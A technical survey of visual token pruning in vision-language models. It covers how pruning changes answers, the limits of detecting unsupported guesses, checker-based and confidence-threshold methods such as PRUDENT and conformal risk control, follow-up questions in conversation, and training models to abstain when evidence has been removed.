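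How often a model can answer correctly without the image depends on the benchmark. *MMGist* (2026) reports 66.7 percent accuracy without images on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams. It attributes such scores to questions whose wording or options reveal the answer, and to questions that test general knowledge. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), the image added 1 to 77 points of accuracy across ten domains.

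The wording of the control prompt also matters. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. They suggest that a model behaving as if it had an image can exploit patterns in a benchmark that it doesn't use when told to guess. Whatever the reason, a control that tells the model the image is missing will underestimate how many answers a pruned model could get right without visual evidence, because a pruned model isn't told that anything was removed.

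### Equal accuracy from different answers

*Silent Hazards of Token Reduction in Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with three questions. Before pruning, a model gets one of them right. After pruning, all three of its answers change and it gets a different one right, so its accuracy is still one third.

To detect such changes, Sun and colleagues measure consistency, the share of questions to which the pruned and unpruned models give the same answer, right or wrong. The table gives accuracy and then consistency for LLaVA-1.5 with VisionZip on three sets of questions with short, open-ended answers.

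| Tokens kept | GQA | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 62.0% / – | 78.5% / – | 58.2% / – |
| 192 | 59.2% / 85.6% | 76.8% / 87.6% | 57.3% / 82.0% |
| 128 | 57.6% / 81.3% | 75.6% / 84.5% | 56.9% / 79.5% |
| 64 | 55.1% / 75.6% | 72.4% / 78.1% | 55.5% / 73.7% |

With 64 tokens, accuracy on TextVQA fell by only 2.7 points, but 26 percent of the answers changed. Consistency doesn't measure how many of the changed answers had been right. If every change was a switch between right and wrong, the model lost about 14.5 points' worth of right answers and gained 11.8. If it corrected no wrong answers, it lost 2.7 points, and the remaining changes replaced one wrong answer with another. The actual loss of right answers is somewhere between 2.7 and 14.5 points, and the split in PAA-Bench would determine it.

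Retraining a model for pruned input can raise its accuracy while making its answers less consistent with the original model's. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 for PruMerge+ raised its TextVQA accuracy from 55.0 to 56.0 percent but lowered its consistency from 75.7 to 68.8 percent. Some disagreement is expected because retraining changes the weights, but a developer who replaced the original model with the retrained one would find that nearly a third of the answers had changed.

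Sun and colleagues trace inconsistency to changes inside the model. In each layer they take the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the attention output, as in the effective rank, and summarise them as

$$\text{IPR}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\bigl(\sum_i\sigma_i^2\bigr)^2}.$$

The IPR is 1 if everything lies along one direction and $1/r$ if $r$ directions share it equally. The sum of the changes in IPR over all layers measures disruption, and its correlation with consistency on GQA was −0.98 across ten pruning set-ups. But removing more tokens probably both disrupts the layers more and changes more answers, so the correlation doesn't prove that the disruption causes the inconsistency.

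The LoFi selector keeps the tokens that contribute most to the main directions. On GQA, VisionZip reached a consistency of 85.6 percent. LoFi reached 89.0 percent with a similar amount of computation, so about one answer in nine still changed.

### Is a correct guess a confabulation?

A correct guess is still a statement that the kept tokens do not support, so it fits the definition of confabulation. The word comes from the study of memory disorders, where researchers have disagreed about whether a confabulation must be false. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* quotes several definitions that require this, and rejects them because the same process can produce true or false statements. For example, a patient with severe amnesia may correctly say that it is Tuesday without remembering the day.

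A rival account defines confabulation as a poorly grounded claim, whether true or false. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* rejects this account for memory, though it accepts that the account can handle true confabulations. The account is hard to apply to pruned models because a guess about a removed region can be well grounded in the rest of the image. Most kitchens have a sink, so a stove and cupboards are good evidence of one.

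The model has no grounds for reporting the sink as something in the picture. "This is a kitchen, so there is probably a sink" would be an honest inference from the kept tokens, but "There is a sink under the window" presents that inference as an observation, and the user will take it as independent evidence about this particular kitchen. It seems right to call the second answer a confabulation even when the sink is there. Asadi and colleagues take a similar view of models that describe an image they never received, calling such an answer a mirage even if every detail is correct.

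One objection is that this makes confabulation hard to identify, since a correct answer doesn't show where it came from. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares the model's answers with and without the image, and treats the result only as a proxy. This proxy can overcount confabulation. A model asked about the colour of a banana will say "yellow" either way, but with the image it may well have used the banana's tokens. A better criterion is whether the answer would have changed if the object had been different. For example, "green" is a report about the kettle if the same pruned model would have called a red kettle red.

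### What to measure in place of average accuracy

A deployer who has labelled questions about their own kind of images can run the model three times: with all tokens, with the pruned set and without an image. The questions that the model gets right with all tokens but wrong without an image are the ones that depended on the image. The share of these that the pruned model still gets right is more informative than its average accuracy. Suppose the model would have got 400 of the 700 right answers in the earlier example without an image. If all 70 lost answers are among the other 300, pruning has lost 23 percent of the answers that depended on the image, while average accuracy has fallen by one point.

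This measure is harsh because it leaves out questions the model happens to guess correctly. Asadi and colleagues cleaned benchmarks by removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. On what remained of MicroVQA, a set of five-option microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 percent with the images, below the 20 percent expected from random choice. The filtering had left only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, and it probably often gave the same answer with the image. Such scores are useful for comparing settings of one model, but they don't estimate how often the model will be right in use.

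VQAv2 contains many pairs of similar images with different answers to the same question. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both and gets at most one right, so a deployer can avoid rewarding this by giving credit only when both answers are correct. For the stove, this means testing equal numbers of photos with the burner on and off.

It also helps to report results separately for questions that need fine detail. In *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) halved the width and height of each image given to Qwen2-VL-7B, which cuts the number of tokens by 75 percent. They sorted the questions that the model had answered correctly at full size by whether it could still answer them from the smaller image. Then they removed 75 percent of the full-size image's tokens with each of four selectors. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the model still correctly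 answered 85 to 87 percent of the questions it could answer from the smaller image, but only 50 to 54 percent of those it could not.

Liao and colleagues conclude that hard questions require sophisticated pruning, but their split can't show this, because a question counts as hard only if the model gets it wrong with the smaller image. On the complete benchmarks, shrinking the image retained 91 percent of the original performance, while the selectors retained 83 to 85 percent. Anyone deploying a model that accepts images of any size should therefore try a smaller image before choosing a selector.

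Consistency is easy to measure on real requests without labels, and a sample of the changed answers will show whether the changes matter. The speed-up needs measuring too, because the number of kept tokens predicts it poorly. Li and colleagues recommend fixing the share of right answers to preserve, then finding the fastest setting that preserves it. With that share set at 95 percent on POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B ran 2.08 times as fast as the unpruned model when DivPrune kept 52 tokens, and 1.98 times as fast when CDPruner kept 16. On TextVQA, the largest speed-up for Qwen3-VL-8B was 1.23 times, so a deployer would save about a fifth of the running time and could lose one right answer in twenty.

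## Whether a bad answer can be detected after pruning

A deployer can use labelled questions to measure how many answers pruning spoils. In use there are no labels, so the system has to judge whether to trust an answer from the answer itself and any signals that come with it. Confidence, the obvious signal, hardly changed in Tan and colleagues' tests when an object lost all its tokens. *Disagree to Prune* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason why such signals fall short and proposes a method, PRUDENT, that looks for the missing evidence outside the kept tokens.

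### Two photos with the same kept tokens

Suppose two photos show the same kitchen, one with a kettle on the stove and one without, and a selector discards every token in which they differ. The kept tokens are then identical. When asked whether there is a kettle, the model answers "no" both times, which is wrong for the first photo and right for the second.

No detector that uses only the kept tokens and the question can tell these cases apart. It receives the same input for both photos, so it classifies both answers the same way. One answer is wrong and the other is right, so it misclassifies one of them.

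The proof covers detectors that use the model's confidence, its internal states, a second model reading the same tokens, or a follow-up prompt asking the model whether it is sure. Better training wouldn't change the result. Such detectors can still be useful on average. A detector might learn that "no" is often wrong when few tokens of a kitchen remain, and flag every such answer. It would correctly flag the answer that missed the kettle, but it would also flag the correct answer about the kitchen without one.

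The proof assumes that the kept tokens contain no information about the removed ones. This is rarely strictly true, because the image encoder mixes information between patches before pruning. Experiments are needed to measure how much this information could help a detector.

### Editing only the removed part

Li and colleagues built pairs of images that differ only in the removed region. They started with questions about documents, charts and other images containing text. InternVL3-38B or InternVL3-8B had answered each question correctly with all tokens and wrongly with 1 percent of them, and the selector had discarded every token showing the answer. The researchers painted over the answer in the image and wrote the model's wrong answer in its place. If a page showed 1998 and the pruned model had answered 1996, the edited page would show 1996, making that answer correct.

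They made 820 such pairs and kept the same token positions in both images.

| | InternVL3-38B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 411 | 409 |
| Pruned model's answer unchanged by the edit | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Unpruned model's answer follows the edit | 74.9% | 69.7% |
| Pairs told apart by a small model with the full image | 63.6% | 63.4% |
| Pairs told apart by the same small model with the kept tokens | 3.5% | 0.5% |

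The last two rows use only the 392 pairs in which pruning changed the answer for the original image but not for the edited one. The median change in the pruned model's confidence was 0.017, so confidence barely helped to tell the images apart.

The 63 percent is not a general detection rate, because the researchers selected questions on which the small model disagreed with the pruned answer and wrote the new text large enough to read. Both choices favoured the small model. The comparison between the last two rows is more informative, because the same small model performs both tasks.

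InternVL3 encodes each tile of an image separately, and an edit can affect any kept token in a tile it changes. The kept tokens were exactly identical in only 30 of the 820 pairs. The pruned answer never changed in those 30, as the proof implies. It changed in about 80 of the other 790, presumably because the kept tokens carried traces of the edit. A detector that relied on such traces would still miss most of these errors.

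Li and colleagues used labels to train a classifier on several signals from the kept tokens, including the large model's confidence and the answers of three smaller models. With 2.5 percent of the tokens kept on text-rich images, using this classifier to choose which questions to answer again gave about half the improvement that PRUDENT achieved without labels. All of the classifier's signals were answers and probabilities, so one trained on the token vectors might find information that these signals don't contain.

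### PRUDENT: checking against the full image

PRUDENT uses a small model, the checker, to answer each question from the full image. When pruning has removed the evidence, the checker can still find it, and its answer often differs from the large model's. PRUDENT uses this disagreement to decide which questions get more tokens, within an average budget $K$:

1. A model with one billion parameters ranks the visual tokens for the question.
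2. The checker, InternVL3-2B in the main experiments, answers from the full image.
3. If the checker's answer has more than ten words, or contains a token with a probability below 0.5, PRUDENT ignores it. The large model then answers once with budget $K$.
4. For all other questions, the large model first answers with half the budget.
5. PRUDENT puts the questions on which the two models disagree first, and sorts them from least to most confident. The large model answers the first quarter of the list again with budget $2K$, and the new answer replaces the old one.

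If the list has more places than disagreements, the remaining questions with the lowest confidence fill the extra places. The average stays at $K$ because $K/2+\tfrac14\cdot 2K=K$. At the 2.5 percent budget, the researchers used 1 percent for the first answer and 5 percent for the second, and the model answered 30 percent of the questions twice. The checker's answer never replaces the large model's because the checker is weaker.

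#### How much of the gain comes from detection

On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, InternVL3-38B scored 71.9 with PRUDENT at 2.5 percent of the tokens. It scored 52.2 with IF-Prune, a selector that learns which tokens matter, and 88.9 without pruning. Most of the lead over IF-Prune comes from PRUDENT's better ranking of the tokens. The next table separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of choosing the questions. It adds the reported gain from each way of choosing them to the score for a single answer.

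| InternVL3-38B on ChartQA, 2.5% of tokens | Score |
|---|---|
| IF-Prune, one answer per question | 52.2 |
| PRUDENT's ranking, one answer per question | 68.8 |
| Second answers chosen by the large model's confidence | 68.6 |
| Second answers chosen by a checker with the kept tokens | 70.6 |
| Second answers chosen by a checker with the full image | 71.9 |
| Second answers chosen with knowledge of which ones improve the score | 77.8 |
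| Unpruned model | 88.9 |

Detection adds about three points to the model's score, and perfect selection would add nine. Even with perfect selection, the model would score 11 points lower than it does without pruning, because doubling the token budget doesn't always restore the evidence.

The gain is modest partly because the second answers have to pay for themselves. Every checked question first gets only half the tokens, which lowers the score. Let $\bar h$ be the average loss from this over the checked questions, $\rho$ the share of them answered again, and $\bar u$ the average improvement from a second answer. The method gains only if

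$$\rho\,\bar u>\bar h.$$

If halving the budget for the first answer lowers the score by 5 points and a quarter of the questions get a second answer, those second answers must improve by 20 points on average to make up the loss. On six text-rich benchmarks with InternVL3-38B, they needed to improve by 32 points at the 2.5 percent budget and improved by 40. At 1 percent they needed 45 points and improved by 43, so the method did slightly worse than answering every question once at the full budget. Choosing the questions at random did worse than that baseline at almost every budget, since going from half the budget to the full budget usually helps more than doubling the full budget.

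#### What makes a good checker

The next table shows how well disagreement detects the answers that pruning changed. The large model kept 1 percent of the tokens in these tests. The figures are average results on text-rich benchmarks for InternVL3-38B and InternVL3-8B. A false alarm is a disagreement about an answer that pruning did not change.

| Checker | Full image: changes found / false alarms | Kept tokens: changes found / false alarms |
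|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 90.1 / 21.6% | 80.2 / 31.1% |
| InternVL3-2B | 91.5 / 13.6% | 76.5 / 23.5% |
| InternVL3-14B | 93.2 / 9.3% | 73.2 / 19.9% |

A larger checker finds more changes and raises fewer false alarms when it sees the full image, but it finds fewer changes when it sees only the kept tokens. When the evidence is missing, the checker and the large model both have to guess, and a checker that resembles the large model is more likely to make the same guess. Smaller checkers still find at least three quarters of the changes because they guess differently. This is compatible with the proof, since they would also disagree with the large model when its guess was right.

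When a checker sees the full image, its flag can be wrong only if its answer differs from the one the large model would have given with all its tokens. If those two answers match, the checker disagrees with the pruned answer exactly when pruning has changed the large model's answer. The 2B checker differed from the unpruned model on 30.5 percent of the text-rich questions, but its flag was wrong on only 10.5 percent, because in many of those cases all three answers were different and the flag was correct.

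The checker and the large model can agree on a wrong answer, including one that the large model would also give with all its tokens. PRUDENT detects damage from pruning, but the unpruned model's errors remain.

The checker also uses some of the time that pruning saves. With a budget of 5 percent on InternVL3-38B, PRUDENT took 421 milliseconds per question, compared with 383 for IF-Prune and 499 for the unpruned model. PRUDENT retained 92.7 percent of the unpruned score, compared with 87.3 percent for IF-Prune. On InternVL3-78B the saving was larger, from 895 to 569 milliseconds. A checker with 2 billion parameters would be a much larger addition, relative to model size, for a model the size of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

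The method can't check descriptions. Two long texts about the same image almost never match word for word, so a mismatch is weak evidence of an error, and the checker is set to abstain. It also abstained on nearly every question asking for an object's coordinates, and on 44 percent of OCRBench, a test of reading text in images. Comparing answers by meaning might extend the method, but a description that leaves out a kettle doesn't contradict one that mentions it.

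### A confidence threshold with a bound on changed answers

Tan and colleagues use a cheaper detector, the pruned model's own confidence, and control its mistakes by choosing the threshold carefully. The model first answers with 11 percent of the visual tokens. If its confidence $c$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, the system returns that answer. Otherwise the model answers again with all tokens:

$$\text{final answer}=\begin{cases}\text{pruned answer} & \text{if } c\ge\tau,\\ \text{unpruned answer} & \text{if } c<\tau.\end{cases}$$

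A higher threshold sends more questions to the second stage. This brings the answers closer to the unpruned model's and costs more computation.

To choose $\tau$, the researchers use conformal risk control, a method for keeping an average error below a target without assuming anything about how the errors are distributed. An error here is a final answer that differs from the unpruned model's, so the method needs no labels. For each of $n$ calibration images, let $L_j(\tau)$ be the share of its questions with such a difference. The system takes the lowest threshold for which

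$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n}L_j(\tau)+1\right)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the target. The added 1 treats the next image as if every answer about it were going to differ.

Calibration on POPE uses 250 of the 500 images, with 18 questions each. For a target of 2 percent, the sum of the $L_j$ can be at most $0.02\times251-1=4.02$, which allows 72 changed answers among the 4,500 calibration questions, or 1.6 percent. With fewer than 49 calibration images, no threshold could meet the target, because the limit on the sum would be negative.

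#### Why the bound holds

Let $\tau^*$ be the lowest threshold at which the average share of changed answers over all $n+1$ images, including the new one, is at most $\varepsilon$. If the images come in random order, the new image is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected share of changed answers at $\tau^*$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The system can't compute $\tau^*$ because it lacks the new image's results. It uses the worst possible result instead, so the threshold it chooses is at least $\tau^*$. Raising the threshold only replaces pruned answers with unpruned ones, which can't add changed answers, so the expected share at the chosen threshold is also at most $\varepsilon$.

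This doesn't conflict with the proof about identical kept tokens. The threshold can't identify which confident denials are wrong. If too many are wrong, the threshold rises until most questions go to the unpruned model, so a poor detector increases computation but the bound still holds.

The bound is an average over images, so the permitted 2 percent could all fall on small objects that lost their tokens. It also compares the system with the unpruned model, and unpruned LLaVA-1.5-7B answers about 13 percent of POPE questions incorrectly. Finally, the bound requires new images to be statistically exchangeable with the calibration images, so a threshold chosen on holiday photos carries no guarantee for receipts.

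#### What the bound costs

The next table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with a target of 2 percent. Cost is the number of input tokens the language model processes, as a share of the unpruned model's. AUROC here measures how well answers that match the unpruned model's can be told apart from those that differ.

| Selector for the first answer | POPE: answers that differ | POPE: AUROC | POPE: cost | GQA: cost |
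|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDPruner | 5.4% | 0.931 | 32% | 72% |
| Coverage selection | 6.9% | 0.921 | 36% | 80% |
| VisionZip | 11.4% | 0.807 | 65% | 89% |
| CLS attention | 11.8% | 0.777 | 73% | 89% |
| FastV | 21.0% | 0.667 | 105% | 108% |

With FastV, the system uses more tokens than running the unpruned model on every question. The first stage uses about 25 percent of the unpruned model's tokens, counting the two full layers, and about 80 percent of the questions then need a second answer from the unpruned model, which brings the total to about 105 percent. Only 21 percent of the first answers differ from the unpruned model's. If confidence identified exactly those, the total would be 46 percent.

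Coverage selection requires 36 percent with confidence as the score, and would require 97 percent with a random score and 26 percent with a perfect one, so confidence achieves most of the possible reduction. In batches of 32, the system answered all 9,000 POPE questions in 207 seconds, compared with 477 for the unpruned model, and answered 17.5 percent of them a second time.

Tan and colleagues tried to repair FastV's signal with the same kind of yes/no correction as in their calibration tests, this time fitted to agreement with the unpruned model. On slightly different data splits, this lowered the compute from 108 to 91 percent of the unpruned model's, which leaves little reason to prune. They also sampled ten answers and used their agreement as the confidence, though ten answers from the same retained tokens contain no more evidence than one. On 3,000 GQA questions, this agreement separated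 right from wrong answers less well than the probability of the ordinary answer did. With coverage selection at 64 tokens, for example, the AUROC was 0.733 for agreement and 0.772 for probability.

Newer models show the same pattern. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the cost on POPE was 41 percent with coverage selection and 95 percent with FastV. On GQA, the figures were 77 and 113 percent.

### Why confidence detects missing objects better than missing digits

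Confidence is a fairly good way to detect wrong answers on POPE with coverage selection because few objects lose all their tokens. When an object loses only some of them, the model is often undecided between "yes" and "no", which lowers its confidence. The model is confidently wrong mainly about objects that have lost all their tokens.

A digit on a chart may occupy only one or two tokens, so pruning tends to either keep it or remove it entirely. If the right number is removed, the model can correctly read a neighbouring number but report it for the wrong bar, and the kept tokens may contain nothing that makes the answer look doubtful. Complete loss becomes more common as the token budget shrinks. In Li and colleagues' tests on text-rich images, every token of the answer had been removed in about a tenth of pruning errors at a 20 percent budget and about half at 1 percent.

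Their results for InternVL3-8B only partly fit this explanation. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over three budgets, for detecting answers that were right with all tokens but wrong after pruning. The second measure ranks answers that disagree with the checker first, then sorts by confidence.

| Benchmark | Usual form of the answer | Confidence | Disagreement, then confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
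| POPE | yes or no | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| MMBench | letter of an option | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| ChartQA | number or word from a chart | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| VQAv2 | a word or two about a photo | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| DocVQA | text from a document | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| OCRBench | text in an image | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Confidence is poor at detecting bad answers on the two tests of reading and no better on VQAv2, which consists mostly of ordinary photos. It does considerably better on ChartQA, which is full of digits, so the form of the answer must matter too. When the model chooses between two or four options, confidence measures how strongly it favors one over the others. When the answer is free-form, its probability also depends on how many ways there are to say the same thing and how predictable the spelling is, so a correct answer can have a low probability for reasons unrelated to the image.

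The checker helps most where confidence alone works poorly. At the 2.5 percent budget on InternVL3-8B, choosing the second answers by confidence alone improved the POPE score by 0.4 points, and adding the checker raised the gain to 0.5. On DocVQA, the gain was 0.8 points with confidence alone and 3.3 with the checker. A threshold on confidence is therefore probably enough for yes/no questions about objects if the selector spreads its tokens over the image. On documents, the same system would still meet its bound if it were calibrated on them, but it would have to send many more questions to the unpruned model.

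### Follow-up questions about a discarded region

Selectors that use the question create a further problem in conversation. *Raincheck* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a basketball photo. The user first asks for the colour of the ball, then for the number on a player's back. A selector guided by the first question keeps the tokens for the ball and discards those for the number. To save time, a system normally reuses the stored image tokens for the whole conversation, so the model no longer has the number when it receives the second question.

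The proof about identical inputs applies here. If the selector pruned tokens before the language model and left no trace of what it removed, the model's input for the second question is the same whether the number on the shirt is 7 or 23. Checking the first answer doesn't help, since "orange" was correct, well supported and probably confident. A detector has to judge each question separately, with access to the original image.

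Huang and colleagues measured how much the selections differ from one question to the next. They used MMTok, a selector that considers both the question and the image, on 48 conversations and kept 30 percent of the tokens. The selection for the first question lacked 19 percent of the tokens MMTok would have chosen for the second on Qwen3-VL-8B, and 17 percent on Qwen3.5-9B. An overlap of about 80 percent is reassuring for questions about the general scene, but a small detail such as a shirt number may lie entirely in the missing tokens.

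*SparseVILA* (Khaki, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest evidence that reusing tokens chosen for one question harms answers to later ones. The researchers built an ideal selector for LLaVA-1.5 that searches for the tokens that best reproduce the unpruned model's answer to the current question. On POPE, the model's accuracy with this selector fell substantially over later questions about the same photo when it couldn't process the image again. No practical selector could choose better tokens for the first question, so the decline must come from reusing them.

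Khaki and colleagues also delete each question and answer from the model's memory before asking the next one, keeping only the image tokens, because earlier questions can reveal later answers. For example, "What is the person in front of the sky doing?" reveals what the person is in front of. In a real conversation, the text would stay in memory, which could help the model answer some questions and pass on errors in others.

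*Accelerating Multimodal Large Language Models with Prior-Corrected Token Reduction* (2026) describes errors of the second kind on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where FastV pruned once, at the first question, and the mistake carried over into later answers. In one case, most of the tokens FastV kept covered a bright white horse, and few covered the front of the trolley behind it. *Spectral Evolution-Guided Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) shows two-question conversations in which the same model, with 192 tokens chosen by FastV, missed a large monitor and read a "Pub" sign as "Drink". The examples in both papers were chosen to promote another selector, so they don't show how common these errors are.

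#### Keeping the discarded tokens available

Two of these papers reduce the need for detection by not permanently discarding all unused tokens. SparseVILA first removes some tokens without using the question, then stores the rest and retrieves a different subset for each question. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, it scored 58.0 on DocVQA, while VisionZip scored 48.5 and FastV scored 33.5 at about the same overall speed. The unpruned model scored 63.6. SparseVILA still permanently removes 60 percent of the tokens in this setting, so a small detail can be lost before the first question.

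Raincheck keeps all the image tokens. The model starts answering from a selected subset and processes the rest while it writes and while the user reads. In a sample of 102 follow-up messages, the median gap before the follow-up was about 101 seconds, which is ample time to finish, so the model has the whole image by the second question. The table gives average scores over all turns of MultiVerse, a set of 647 conversations about images, with MMTok selecting 30 percent of the tokens at the start.

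| Model | All tokens | 30%, rest discarded | 30%, rest added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.4 | 48.8 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.9 | 37.5 | 43.1 |

Adding the tokens later recovered most of the loss, which came mainly from the first question rather than the follow-ups. On Qwen3-VL-8B, adding them improved the first answer by 13.2 points and the second by 6.5, so pruning had evidently removed much that the first question needed too. Words the model has already written don't change, so a mistake at the start of the first answer stays in the conversation even after the evidence against it is added.

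Raincheck shortened the wait for the first word by up to 24 percent, but it saves hardly any computation because the model eventually processes every token. A deployer who prunes to serve more users per machine therefore gains little from it.

For such a deployer, a precaution that takes less compute would be to store the image encoder's output, which for LLaVA-1.5 is only 576 vectors per image, and rank all of it again for each new question. If the system has discarded many of the top-ranked tokens, it should process the image again before answering. This check wouldn't depend on the model's confidence, but it would give little warning if it used a ranking like FastV's, which often misses the object in the question.

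## Teaching or telling a model to refuse when evidence has been removed

PRUDENT and the confidence threshold check a pruned model's answers without changing the model. Another approach is to train the model to refuse when the evidence has been removed. *Compression-Aware Abstention* (Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari, 2026) did this with language models that answer questions about text.

Long texts raise the same problem as images. The key-value cache grows with every token, so compression methods delete the entries they rate as unimportant. If those entries held the answer, the model often makes one up. For example, Qwen2.5-7B was asked who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. Compression had removed the founder's name, Mike Medavoy, and the model answered "Kevin Smith".

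Compression also affects longer outputs. In *Anchoring the Cache*, Fu, Luo and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3-8B summarise news articles with a cache budget of 64 tokens, and its hallucination score rose to 3.36 times its full-cache score. LLaVA-1.5, by contrast, mostly leaves objects out of its descriptions when FastV prunes the image, so results for text may not carry over to images.

### Building the examples from compression masks

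To learn when to refuse, a model needs some examples where the evidence was kept and others where it was removed. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari used two-step questions from MuSiQue, a question set that also gives the short answer to each step. They located both answers, typically three tokens each, in the text. KVzip, a compressor, then produced a mask listing the tokens it would keep at a given budget.

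For each of the two answers, the survival $\rho_k$ is the share of its tokens that the compressor kept. The lower of the two values decides the label:

$$\text{label}=\begin{cases}\text{answer} & \text{if } \min_k\rho_k\ge 0.8,\\ \text{refuse} & \text{if } \min_k\rho_k<0.3,\\ \text{leave out} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a three-token name loses one or two of its tokens, its survival is 0.67 or 0.33, and the researchers leave the example out. They label the example "refuse" if either name is entirely removed, because the question needs both steps.

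The labels only work when the evidence is this short. The researchers first tried whole paragraphs of about 100 tokens. When the compressor kept half the text, it kept roughly half of every paragraph, so every example fell between the two thresholds and none was usable.

The researchers cut the deleted tokens out of the text and trained the model to give either the correct answer or a fixed sentence saying it cannot determine the answer from the available context. They used about 2,600 examples and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights with 0.13 percent as many parameters as Qwen2.5-7B.

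GPT-5 checked 400 of the labels and rejected 55 of the 200 "answer" labels, usually because the answer was still in the text but the passage linking it to the question had been removed. The training therefore sometimes rewarded answers that the remaining text didn't support.

### What training changed

The researchers tested the models on 463 compressed texts, 366 of which no longer contained the evidence. On those 366, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B gave 232 wrong answers and refused only about 100 times. After training, its wrong answers fell to 7. On the 97 texts that still had the evidence, its correct answers rose from 47 to 54. The same procedure reduced Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers from 228 to 10.

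The overall score, which the researchers call honest accuracy, is less informative. It counts both correct answers and appropriate refusals. The adapter scored 86 percent, but a model that always refused would score 79 percent, because most of the test texts lack the evidence. Refusing whenever the compressor has kept less than 80 percent of the text, regardless of its content, would score 93 percent, but only if all the remaining answers were correct.

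Results at a single budget are more useful because the amount of missing text no longer reveals the label. At a budget of 50 percent, 22 of the 48 questions were answerable, compared with 69 of 73 at 80 percent.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Honest accuracy, 50% of text kept | Answerable questions refused, 80% of text kept |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44% | 17% |
| Untrained, with an instruction to refuse if evidence is lacking | 54% | 49% |
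| Trained on masks from one compressor | 65% | 3% |
| Trained on masks from three compressors | 69% | 10% |

Training worked better than the instruction at the 50 percent budget, but with 48 questions the difference could be due to chance. At 80 percent the difference is clear. The instruction made the model refuse about half of the questions it had the evidence to answer, while the trained models refused at most a tenth of them.

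Two further tests checked whether the model responds to the missing evidence or only to the shorter text. In the first, the researchers took 22 answerable questions and kept either the half of the text that KVzip rated most important or the other half, which was equally long. The adapter trained on three compressors answered 14 questions correctly from the important half and refused all 22 with the other half.

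In the second test, Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari removed only the answer tokens and filled the space with other tokens from the text. Refusals rose from 16 to 57 percent, so the model still answered 43 percent of the questions without the evidence. It seems to be much better at detecting the loss of most of the relevant text than the loss of one name. The adapter trained on one compressor gave wrong answers in all four test cases where the compressor had kept 80 percent of the text but dropped the evidence. They conclude that the adapter had learned the easy version of the task.

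An adapter trained on only one compressor also did worse with other compressors. In 89 cases it refused correctly when KVzip had chosen the tokens but gave a wrong answer when another compressor, SnapKV, had chosen them. Training on three compressors corrected 82 of these. A model trained to refuse using tokens selected by DivPrune might similarly fail when FastV selects them.

### Results on a physically compressed cache

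In the tests above, the model received the shortened text as a new prompt and never processed the deleted words. In actual use, the model processes the full text before the compressor deletes entries from the cache. When Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari repeated the test this way, the refusals degraded much less than the answers did.

With 80 percent of the cache left, the untrained model correctly answered only 1 of the 69 questions whose evidence had survived, compared with 36 when it received the shortened text as a prompt. An adapter trained directly on compressed caches answered 22 correctly and 21 wrongly, and refused the other 26.

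Its honest accuracy over all budgets was 82 percent, only three points better than always refusing. It refused nearly all of the questions whose evidence was gone, but it would be of little use to someone who needs answers. Surprisingly, the untrained model failed almost completely even with four fifths of the cache intact. Something in the set-up other than the missing evidence may have contributed, and a control run with the complete cache would help test this.

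Shortening the prompt resembles the image-pruning method DivPrune, and compressing the cache resembles PruneHal, which prunes only after the model has processed the whole image. FastV falls between the two.

### What an image model could learn from

No published study appears to have run an equivalent test on pruned images. In *Disagree to Prune*, Li and colleagues cite the text study but no counterpart for images. Researchers could build such a test from Tan and colleagues' object masks, which show how much of each object a selector kept. They could label a question "answer" if enough of the relevant object survived and "refuse" if none did.

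Teaching or telling a model to refuse would work best for questions that presuppose the object. If someone asks what colour the kettle is and the kept tokens show no kettle, something is probably missing. But "Is there a kettle?" doesn't presuppose one. When the kept tokens are the same, a model can't distinguish a kitchen that lost its kettle to pruning from one that never had a kettle, so it can't learn to refuse in the first case and answer "no" in the second.

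Despite this detection limit, a model can still appropriately answer "I can't tell from the parts I received" for both kitchen photos, although this replaces a correct "no" for the kitchen without a kettle. Training examples would have to be labeled so that "no" counts as unsupported whenever the removed area could have held the object. At 64 tokens, that would apply to most questions about small objects.

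#### Cues in the input

Text with half of its tokens missing usually looks damaged. One of the untrained model's answers mentions a "Fieldillusionist", which looks like the remains of two words run together. A model can learn to refuse when text has such breaks. The kept tokens of a pruned image have no broken grammar, but training could teach a model to use other cues.

The simplest sign of pruning is the number of tokens. Without pruning, LLaVA-1.5 always receives 576 visual tokens, so a count of 64 would make it obvious. For Qwen2.5-VL the count is less informative, because a small image also has few tokens. Position numbers are more informative if the software preserves them. vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, appears to leave the kept tokens of a pruned video at their original places in the grid. With Qwen3-VL, a frame's timestamp also stays in the input even if pruning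 has removed all of the frame's visual tokens, which leaves a visible gap.

These cues show how much is missing and sometimes where, but not what was there. They might still be enough for some questions. If the stove's tokens survive and the grid has a gap just above them, a model could learn to refuse when asked what is on the stove, although DivPrune's renumbering would remove this cue.

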